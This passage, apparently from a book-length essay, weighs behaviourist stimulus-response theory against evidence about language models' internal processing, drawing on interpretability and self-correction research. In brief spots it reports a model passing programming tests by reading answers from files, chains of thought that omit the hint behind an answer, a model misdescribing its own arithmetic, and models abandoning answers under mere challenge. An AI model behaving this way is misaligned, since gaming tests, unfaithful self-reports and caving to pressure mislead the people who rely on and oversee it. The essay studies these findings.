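People's choices showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains, expecting activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, to follow stored values alone. Activity there reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This makes it less likely that the two kinds belong to neatly separate systems.

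The stored values may not be habits in the sense used in the lever experiments. De Wit and colleagues report that people who relied more on computed values in the two-step task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but that reliance on stored values was unrelated to how well they adjusted. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether habits are instead whole sequences of actions performed as a unit, an idea compatible with Hull's theory.

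A behaviourist can also explain the choices themselves. The person remembers which of two options she chose, which of two screens appeared and whether she won, which makes eight combinations. She could learn a link from each combination to her next choice, and these eight links would imitate computed values as long as the rules of the task stayed the same. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by announcing that Left now usually leads to yellow. Someone who computes values could adjust at once, while someone who relies on the eight links would choose wrongly until she had relearned them.

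### Colour or motion

The Würzburg psychologists changed the task and kept the digits the same, but their participants might have repeated the instruction to themselves, which monkeys can't do. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes a 2013 experiment in which Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues showed monkeys a patch of randomly moving coloured dots. A cue told them whether to report the main colour or the main direction of movement. Suppose red and leftward movement both call for a left response, and green and rightward movement call for a right one. If the dots are mostly red and mostly moving right, the correct response is left when colour matters and right when motion does.

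The obvious stimulus-response reply is that the cue is part of the stimulus. This is a good account of what the monkeys did, because the experimenter can name the cue and the dots beforehand. It is also better than the reply about the referee's first verdict, because anyone can see the cue.

But it doesn't explain how the cue makes a monkey use colour and ignore motion. The monkey could have a separate link to a response for every combination of cue, colour and motion it has met, or it could have learned to use one feature and ignore the other. An experimenter could try to distinguish these possibilities by testing the monkey on new mixtures of dots. If it had only separate links, it would have to rely on the new mixtures' resemblance to old ones, and strong but irrelevant motion might mislead it.

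Mante and colleagues also trained an artificial recurrent neural network to do the task. The units in a recurrent network feed activity back to one another, so earlier inputs can affect how it handles later ones. The network learned to respond to colour or motion according to the context, although it contained only simple units and the connections between them.

How the monkeys' brains do this is still uncertain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and found two mechanisms that explained the recordings equally well. In one, the context changes how the cortex processes its input. In the other, the context slightly changes the input before it reaches the cortex. Tolman's phrase "allowed in" suits the second mechanism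 better, since in the first the irrelevant feature gets in but has little effect on the decision. In both models, the context causes the selection, so the monkey doesn't need an uncaused activity to choose between colour and motion.

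## Is a language model's output a response to its prompt?

Like Mante's network, which dealt with coloured dots, a language model is a neural network, but it takes in and produces text. People often say that its output is merely a response to its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Behaviourists could rarely find the stimulus for an ordinary human remark, but with a language model the stimulus seems to be visible on the screen.

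### One token at a time

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a language model gets from a text to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and the context determines how much each of those other tokens contributes. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can add information about "class" to the list for "it". Finally, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability.

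A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its n tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × … × P(tn | prompt, t1, …, tn−1)

Suppose that after some question, the probability of "Yes" is 0.6, the probability of a comma after "Yes" is 0.5, and the probability of "but" after the comma is 0.2. The probability that the model begins its answer with "Yes, but" is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

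These calculations depend on billions of numbers called weights, which come from training. In the main stage of training, a program goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model continues a text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on answers that people have ranked. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

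With fixed weights, a language model always produces the same probabilities from the same text, apart from small rounding errors. It therefore fits the fixed map R = f(S), where S is the text and R is the list of probabilities, although Pavlov's dogs and even a pond animal did not. The model can recompute from the text anything it has to carry over from one token to the next.

### The same prompt, a different verdict

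An editor gives a model a paper and asks whether the journal should accept it. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4. If the editor runs the same prompt twice, the two answers will differ with a probability of

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

So the model's verdicts on two runs differ 48 per cent of the time, although only the draw has changed. Even if "yes" had a probability of 0.99, the verdicts would still differ about 2 per cent of the time.

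These reversals can look thoughtful. Once the program has drawn "no", the model computes every later token from a text that contains "no", so it will probably give reasons for rejecting the paper, or for accepting it if the draw was "yes". The editor would then have two well-argued reports with opposite conclusions, solely because of one draw.

A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31. Two answers to the same prompt then differ 43 per cent of the time. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the editor always gets "yes". But the model's probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, so this consistency doesn't show that the case for accepting the paper is any clearer.

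Runs can differ for other reasons too. Computers round off long sums, and the order in which they add the numbers can vary, which occasionally changes a close choice even at a temperature of zero. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists larger differences. Developers may have changed the weights or the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the model may have different tools, or it may receive more or less of the earlier conversation. Someone who types the same question on two different days may therefore not be giving the model the same input.

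### Hull's chain in writing

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If someone asks about the 8:40 train, the model might write out the sums that the woman at home did in her head. Each token the model outputs becomes part of its next input, so it is a response that becomes a stimulus. Hull had to assume that such responses existed, but anyone can read the ones in a chain of thought.

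Lashley's objection that a movement has no fixed successor doesn't apply to a language model's chain of tokens, because each token depends on all the text before it, not just on the previous token. But the model can use all that text only because it does far more within each step than Hull's links could.

In Hull's table for an animal choosing its next response, the strength from the inner stimulus and the strength from the drive add up. Links that only add can't track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A new 1 must make the answer "odd" more likely than a new 0 would if the last answer was "even", and less likely if the last answer was "odd". But if the digit and the last answer each add a fixed amount to the tendency to say "odd", replacing 0 with 1 has the same effect in both cases. Suppes avoided this problem by treating each pair of digit and answer as a separate stimulus.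 A network with several layers can compute such combinations, including new ones. A behaviourist who points to the written chain as the model's thinking therefore leaves out most of the computation.

### What the written steps add

The written steps matter because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, has a fixed number of layers. It can therefore do only so many calculations one after another before it produces a token, however long the input is. Millière and Buckner note that a transformer provably cannot solve some problems unless people change its design or how they run it.

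Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person would find the final order by updating the row after each swap. If a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, no transformer that answers immediately can find the final order for lists of every length. But each step is easy for a transformer that writes down the new order after each swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about ten steps for a thousand tokens, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, as Suppes's learner could when it made a response at each step. If it can grow as any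 fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These proofs assume a slightly generalised design, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

In the same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reported that small transformers did much better at problems like the one with the cups when they learned to write the intermediate steps. But the content of the steps isn't always what helps. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering, which improved their answers on some artificial problems. The dots gave the network more positions at which to calculate. They can't have worked as Hull's response-produced stimuli would, because they were the same for every problem. The models learned to use the dots only with special training,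 so this finding doesn't show that the content of ordinary written steps makes no difference to the answers.

### Behaviourism for and against the models

Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, criticises language models as stimulus-response machines. The text so far is the stimulus, the next token is the response, and the layers in between are like the unobserved links that some behaviourists proposed inside the organism. Roitblat argues that psychologists gave up such theories because the theories couldn't explain thinking, so a machine built the same way can't think. On this view, the machine cannot represent whether a statement is true, merely supposed or forbidden. It will output "Dutch" for a painting by Caravaggio, who was Italian, if the context is similar enough to those in which "Dutch" comes next.

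A radical behaviourist can accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. A machine that learns by adjusting connections now writes fluent English, though critics said that associative learning could never produce language. On this view, the prompt works like the light over the rat's lever, the hidden layers are covert behaviour, and training is reinforcement. The model can write new sentences because a new prompt brings together elements that it learned separately. Many different internal arrangements might produce the same behaviour, so the behaviourist explains it by the training history.

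The comparison with reinforcement fits only part of a language model's training. In Skinner's experiments, food rewarded something the rat had done, but in the main stage of a model's training, the program makes the correct next token more probable whatever the model would have written. Suppes's trainer worked in the same way. The later stage, in which people rank whole answers, is closer to Skinner's experiments.

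Language models are strong evidence against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples of text. They are weaker evidence about children, since Millière and Buckner point out that a model is trained on vastly more words than any child encounters. Their fluency also doesn't show whether training has produced a huge set of links or something else. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the models.

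### What training has built

A token's probability is a model's output, though Roitblat writes as if it were all the model stored about the token. Researchers have begun to find out what produces that probability. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should make "are" more probable than "is", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model became worse at choosing the verb, so the information was helping to cause the output, like the holes in Bower's piano roll. Other researchers trained models only on text in which the verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form when many words came between the two, which conflicts with Roitblat's claim that a model has to learn every link between a context and a token independently.

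Yetman (2025) argues from similar results in *Representation in large language models* that models don't just look up answers in a table of stored inputs and outputs. For Yetman, an inner state represents something if it carries information about it and the system's use of that information helps cause behaviour that holds up when conditions change a little. For example, a small model learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves. When its training data left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on a test that included those games.

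Researchers could also read the position on the board from this model's internal activity. When they changed that activity as if a square now belonged to the other player, the model's next move suited the altered board. Later work suggests that the model uses a collection of local rules, some of which conflict, instead of a single consistent representation of the board. Even so, those rules apply to positions that were not in its training data.

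Yetman also describes a test of a model trained on ordinary text. The prompt gave sixty colour codes with their names, and the model then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the names at random. When they instead reassigned the names systematically, preserving the relations between the colours, the figure was 36 per cent. A behaviourist might call this generalisation, like the pigeon's pecking at a yellow disk, but the model's training had not taught it these names, and its weights didn't change during the test. It must have made some use of the relations between the colours, although its top three answers still left out the right name about two-thirds of the time.

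Some mistakes fit the behaviourist account better. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. The familiar wording evidently prompted the usual answer. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two", though it was Noah who built the Ark. These errors show that models and people sometimes answer by association, but not that they always do.

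It is less clear whether models represent truth. Friedman and Duede report that programs trained to detect truth in a model's internal activity worked for positive statements but failed for negative ones. Later attempts were more successful, though researchers still disagree about what they have found.

### Does everything trace back to an input?

*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* accepts that models can produce new and even surprising results, citing an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the paper argues that a model lacks the freedom of ordinary human speech. It produces an output when it receives an input, and none otherwise. Chomsky complained that Skinner could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, but the paper says this problem doesn't arise with a language model.

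The argument also applies to agents, systems that let a model take actions such as editing files or running code, check the results and continue. The paper reviews a catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds that each serves an identifiable human goal. Some agents collect data from their surroundings to try to anticipate what a user wants, but those data are also inputs, even if the agent acts much later.

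The paper also answers two objections. The first is that someone could start an agent at random, but random behaviour has no particular tendency to suit the occasion. The second is that someone could release agents into an open environment, as happened in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Agents there wrote over 120,000 posts within days and discussed a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered the agents and told them what to post about, and a timer regularly prompted them to take part.

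This shows that someone can identify an input before the output appears. But the test that Chomsky's criticism suggested also requires the theorist to say which response the stimulus will make more likely. If we know only that there was a prompt, we can predict only that the model will write something. Similarly, if the host asks the visitor what she thinks of his painting, he can be fairly sure that she will say something, but he can't predict that she will mention the camping trip.

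The argument about agents is even weaker. If an action can count as tied to an input after any length of time, and the input can be anything the agent has read, then most human actions also count as tied to inputs, including the passenger's answer to the police about the blue car. Even if nobody has found inputs that determine what people say, that is only a difference in what we know about people and machines.

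### "It's only responding"

People often use the prompt to dismiss other explanations of a model's output, as when they say that the model isn't reasoning because it is only responding to its prompt. Grzankowski and colleagues criticise a similar argument, that a model isn't reasoning because it only predicts the next token. They say this argument works only if the two explanations compete and next-token prediction is the better one.

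It isn't obvious that an output can't be both a response to a prompt and a product of reasoning. A physiologist can explain why a woman reached for a glass by describing her nerves and muscles, and it may still be true that she reached for it because she was thirsty. Similarly, a model may need some logic to predict the token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

The explanation about tokens isn't clearly better either, because it fits whatever the model writes. So does "it responded to its prompt", which is equally true of a valid proof, an invalid one and a refusal to answer. By contrast, if the model can reason about other people's false beliefs, it should at least handle new stories involving such beliefs, and we can test whether it does.

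Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience, since a model could have picked these up from human reports in its training data. For simpler states such as beliefs, they think people's readiness to attribute them to models is some evidence that doing so is appropriate. This evidence is rather weak, since people have also attributed such states to much simpler chatbots. Their argument shows that a model's only predicting the next token does not rule out reasoning, but it does not establish whether a particular model reasons.

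### Behaviour or mechanism?

In 2026 researchers disagreed about what evidence could settle such questions. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that outputs alone can't show that a system reasons, because no test of them could distinguish a system that works out its answers from one that looks up the same answers in a table. Konigsberg thinks that people who judge AI by its test scores are repeating the behaviourists' mistake, and that psychologists began to explain thinking only when they again allowed questions about inner processes.

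Friedman and Duede want to start from behaviour because, they say, nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They add that a state inside a model might be a belief or might be something the model treats as true only for present purposes. The difference shows up when the stakes change. If a model says that a mushroom is edible, one could ask again for someone about to cook it. If the answer changed, that would suggest the model hadn't believed it, though the model might also have learned from its training texts that people answer more cautiously when someone may eat the mushroom than when the question is part of a quiz.

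Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, also call for tests of behaviour, but as a complement to studies of a model's inner workings. They imagine two negotiators who get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An observer can't tell them apart by the discount alone, but can by watching them negotiate, and might also do so by changing the situation.

Konigsberg is right that a complete table would pass every test, but such a table is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real shortcuts are incomplete, so a new case can expose them, as the altered riddle did. Roitblat cites a report that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did well on some programming tests partly because it read the answers in the files. Watching how the model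 got its answers was more informative than the scores. But even when a model succeeds, its behaviour often leaves several possible explanations. To find out whether information about singular and plural was causing the choice of verb, researchers had to erase that information inside the model.

### What started it, and what would have changed it?

"The output is a response to its prompt" sounds like a complete explanation partly because it's unclear what is being explained. It could be what started the output, what determined its content, or what would have changed it.

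A language model's output is usually triggered by a prompt. If the editor hadn't submitted the paper and asked for a verdict, the model would have written nothing about it.

The content of the output depends on the model's weights, the calculations made with them on this particular text, and the random draws that select each token, as well as on the prompt. If the editor gave the same prompt to a model that had been through only the main stage of training, it might continue with more questions for referees instead of a verdict.

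What would have changed the output depends on which difference the editor is asking about:

| What the editor compares | What accounts for the difference |
|---|---|
| The verdicts on two different papers, if they differ reliably over many runs | The prompts |
| Two verdicts on one paper from the same model with the same settings | The draws |
| A verdict from one model and a list of questions from another, given the same prompt | Training |
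| The same model's answers before and after researchers alter its internal activity | The inner processing |

Even when the prompt accounts for a difference, the editor may need to know which part of the prompt mattered. If removing the proof on page 9 lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.1, while correcting a misprint leaves it at 0.6, the verdict depends on the proof. A model that relied on the author's reputation would respond differently to these edits. Both models would be responding to their prompts, but only the one that relied on the proof would be doing anything like what the journal wanted.

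### People get prompts too

Needing a prompt doesn't distinguish a model very clearly from a person. Referees usually write reports only when an editor asks them to. Much of what people say is a reply to somebody, and people don't conclude that a speaker wasn't thinking just because the question made a particular reply very likely.

People also speak when nobody has asked them anything, and they sometimes ignore a question. But a timer can start a model without a message from a user, as it did on Moltbook, and so can a camera when somebody walks into the room. A model can also, in a sense, leave a message unanswered if the first token it produces marks the end of its output. A defender of the Cartesian argument would say that a timer is still an input, which is true, but people also respond to inputs of this kind, such as alarm clocks.

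What happens between prompts is a better contrast between the proof-reader and the model. The proof-reader missed the mistake about the bridge but realised it on the bus home, when nobody was asking him about bridges. A model does no computation after it finishes an answer, so it can't reconsider that answer between prompts. A programmer could change this by running the model every hour on its own notes, with no new message from anyone. The new output might identify the problem with the dates or just repeat the earlier answer, and the timer that started the run wouldn't explain which of these happened.

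## Experiments on planning, revision and self-checking in language models

In 2026, agents built on language models took actions that nobody had asked for, so their prompts alone did not explain what they did. To find out what else is at work, researchers can keep the prompt the same, alter one part of the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Nobody could do this with Watson's colleague as he puzzled over the pan, but it is much like spoiling a rat's food and leaving the lever alone.

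### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. One might expect this because a language model writes one token at a time. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

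The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed to lead up to it. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, injecting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

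This looks rather like Hull's anticipatory goal response, a small part of the final response that occurs early and evokes the steps leading to it. But in Hull's theory, those steps become linked to the goal response when the animal takes them on its way to the goal, and training is unlikely to have linked shelves and stories to "green" in this way. The model also hadn't written "rabbit" or anything else at the line break that could act as a response-produced stimulus. So the result supports the internal-state view. A behaviourist could call the feature a central stimulus, with better grounds than Hull had because researchers can record it and change it separately from the word it leads to, but it would still function as a goal.

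Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes.

Most of the other models researchers have tested seem not to rely on a stored rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a simple program could often predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and varied a lot between them. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it hardly ever switched.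 To change the rhyme in those models, Ma and Rui had to alter the activity at the last word of the first line, such as "fright".

Qwen and Llama apparently go back to the visible word when producing a rhyme, which fits the stimulus-response view better, since the rhyme at the end of the line still depends on a stimulus in the prompt. Information about the rhyme was present in these models at the line break, but they made almost no use of it there, so internal-state theorists cannot assume that a model uses information just because it is present.

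*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test for planning. A representation inside the model must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass when they write "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" is coming. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by adding a chosen pattern to their activity, but this isn't enough to pass the stricter test.

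### The same passage, a different question

A diner with a nut allergy and one who is short of money take different things from the same menu. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some of the experiments on other Claude models.

For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction of change in the model's internal activity that makes it more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand texts so that the direction would not depend on any one context. They could then list the words most active inside the model at a given moment, including words it never writes. They could also swap two words by exchanging the amounts of activity in their two directions and leaving the rest unchanged.

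In one test, the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, a swap produced the answer that suited the new word 70 per cent of the time. Each swap left the prompt unchanged, so the prompt can't explain the change in answers.

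To study selection, the researchers gave the model the same passage with different tasks. One passage had lines of about the same length. When the task was to continue the passage, the model broke its lines in roughly the right place, and no numbers were among the most active words. When the task was to say how long a line was, numbers became active at twenty points in the text and the model answered "46". The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties. This changed the answer to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

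As a behaviourist can point out, the question is part of the stimulus, like the cue for Mante's monkeys to report colour or motion. The experiment is therefore no evidence of an uncaused activity. But the model needs the line length for both tasks, and only one of them depends on the active number words. Explaining that difference requires a description of how the model handles the information, which the text of the question doesn't provide.

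In another experiment, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and stated that the last result had made the model either happy or sad. It included an instruction to consider whether to repeat the last choice or switch. Although both options were in the prompt, only the appropriate one was strongly active inside the model, "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping this activity between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both cases. The prompt therefore caused the selection and the selection caused the choice, as the internal-state view predicts. The result also fits the weak form of the activity view.

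The method covers only single-token words, and the activity it picks out accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's overall activity. When the researchers swapped one item for another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or its language, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer.

The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory about which information in the human brain becomes conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss that question in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). These experiments test how a model's internal activity affects its output, not whether the model is conscious.

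### Hiding the first answer

An experimenter can test how a model's first answer affects its second by deleting the first answer from the text. To run the same test on the referee, the experimenter would have to make her forget her first verdict.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers, and then asked them again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included another model's supposed answer and accuracy. The experimenters had invented this other model, so they could choose whether its answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was left out.

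Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible first answer but sometimes changed a hidden one, despite having no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues attribute those changes to random draws and small differences in wording, so the rate of these changes measures how often an answer changes through noise.

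This result supports an explanation in terms of chained stimuli. The first answer was a response that became part of the next input and made the same response more likely, as conditioning theory would predict.

But Gemma could also correct an earlier answer. In a much easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed these false answers 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own. A link from "my answer was b" to "b" can't explain this difference, because the effect of the earlier answer depended on whether it was correct. The model had to compare the answer with the question, which is a simple form of evaluation.

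Gemma was much worse at evaluating advice. Some prompts stated that the adviser was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have made no difference. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it had originally given its own a probability above about 77 per cent. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the laws of probability justify, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the same bias, which looks more like a reaction to disagreement than a judgement of how much evidence the disagreement provided.

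In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers without offering any advice, asking only questions like "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time and became less accurate. These were early models, and newer ones may change their answers less often. Still, "Are you sure?" contains no evidence about the answer, and giving in to it involves no evaluation, whether by a model or a person, so these reversals support the stimulus-response view fairly well.

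### What "Wait" does

For a while, models seemed unable to usefully check their own reasoning. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback, they often failed to remove mistakes and sometimes did worse. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens because the same weights produce both the answer and the criticism, so the model misses the same mistakes when reviewing as when answering.

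Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that this can't be the only reason. He put the same mistake in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For example, the mistake might be that 1 + 1 is 3. Models often corrected the user and left the identical mistake alone in their own reply. They were therefore able to correct it but didn't. Tsui measured the gap with the formula

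blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 times out of 100 when the mistake is the user's, but 20 times out of 100 when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 0.75, because its success rate is 75% lower for its own mistakes. The average blind spot across 14 models was 0.645.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after a mistake in their own reply. The last column is for versions of the same models trained to write out long reasoning.

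| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

"Wait" is a good example of a stimulus in the behaviourist's sense, because anyone can specify it beforehand and it has a large, predictable effect. Past training also seems to explain the effect. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no "Wait", "However" or similar word, while in two large sets written by reasoning models the typical example contained 30 and 170 of them. When he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot fell by 76 per cent. Several reasoning models tend to begin with a word like "Wait" when they meet a mistake in their own reply, and the word is then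 an observable response-produced stimulus.

A supporter of internal states can use the same result to argue that the correction has to come from the way the model processes the problem. "Wait" contains no information about what the mistake is or how to fix it, yet it leads to the right sum after a wrong sum, and to a different step after a wrong step in a longer problem. Similarly, the instruction to add in Ach's experiment didn't make any particular number more likely until the digits appeared.

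Tsui also triggered corrections without adding a word. In two small models, he measured the difference in internal activity between a user's mistake and the model's own. When he shifted the activity for the model's own mistake towards the pattern for a user's, the models corrected themselves more often. Adding "Wait" had barely moved the activity in this direction, so the word and the shift seem to work in different ways. A theory that explains every correction by a word like "Wait" is therefore wrong, but these experiments don't show whether the corrections come from conditioned links or something more like a procedure.

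Every problem in the benchmark started with a mistake, so the results can't show how often "Wait" makes a model change a correct answer. But a random change would seldom produce the right answer to a maths problem, so the word must do more than cause random changes.

Models' own mistakes are also harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Han and colleagues' explanation may well account for many of the mistakes they missed, because a model that can't solve a problem is likely to have trouble noticing that its answer is wrong.

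### Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

When a reasoning model writes "Wait" and then a better answer, its chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how it reached that answer, but the written steps do affect it. When Tsui planted mistakes, many models carried on from a false step to a false conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active words at each point inside Sonnet 4.5. This damaged its answers to school maths problems much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to hold internally. These findings support an account based on response-produced stimuli, at least for problems that take several steps.

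A model's account of its reasoning can leave out or misdescribe what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it got 95. One set of features computed an approximate total, near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and it is no doubt how people usually explain it in the model's training texts.

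In that case the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have caused the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning written before the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

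The hint is an external stimulus with a predictable effect, so a behaviourist can also claim this result as support. But the result weakens the claim that the chain of thought is Hull's chain made visible, because the written text often omits a link that helped produce the answer. People also give reasons that omit the real cause, like the child who says he is checking his shoe for spiders. An editor who asks a model to review a paper should therefore not assume that the report gives the real reasons for the verdict. To find them, she would have to edit the paper and compare the verdicts.

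### Getting better without new input

Han and colleagues ask whether models can improve their verdicts using only what they have already read, as the proof-reader on the bus did. In a theoretical paper with no new experiments, they argue that models improve reliably only when something outside them checks at least one stage of the process.

A method called self-consistency made several models more accurate at school maths without an outside check, but it doesn't require the model to evaluate anything. The model answers the same question many times, 40 in the original experiments, and a program takes the most common answer. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of five independent runs will be right about 68 per cent of the time, because some of the random errors cancel out. If the model has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will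 be right about 32 per cent of the time, so voting makes it worse. The improvement supports neither chained stimuli nor internal states, since combining repeated readings from a noisy instrument can reduce error in the same way.

Other methods change the model itself. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the developers train the model on that reasoning. The model then does better on problems outside the set. It has learned from its own writing, but somebody had to supply the correct answers. Suppes's second learner was in much the same position, because it made its own silent steps and was told only whether the final answer was right. A neobehaviourist can fairly count STaR as support for his account of where procedures come from, even if the model ends up with a procedure.
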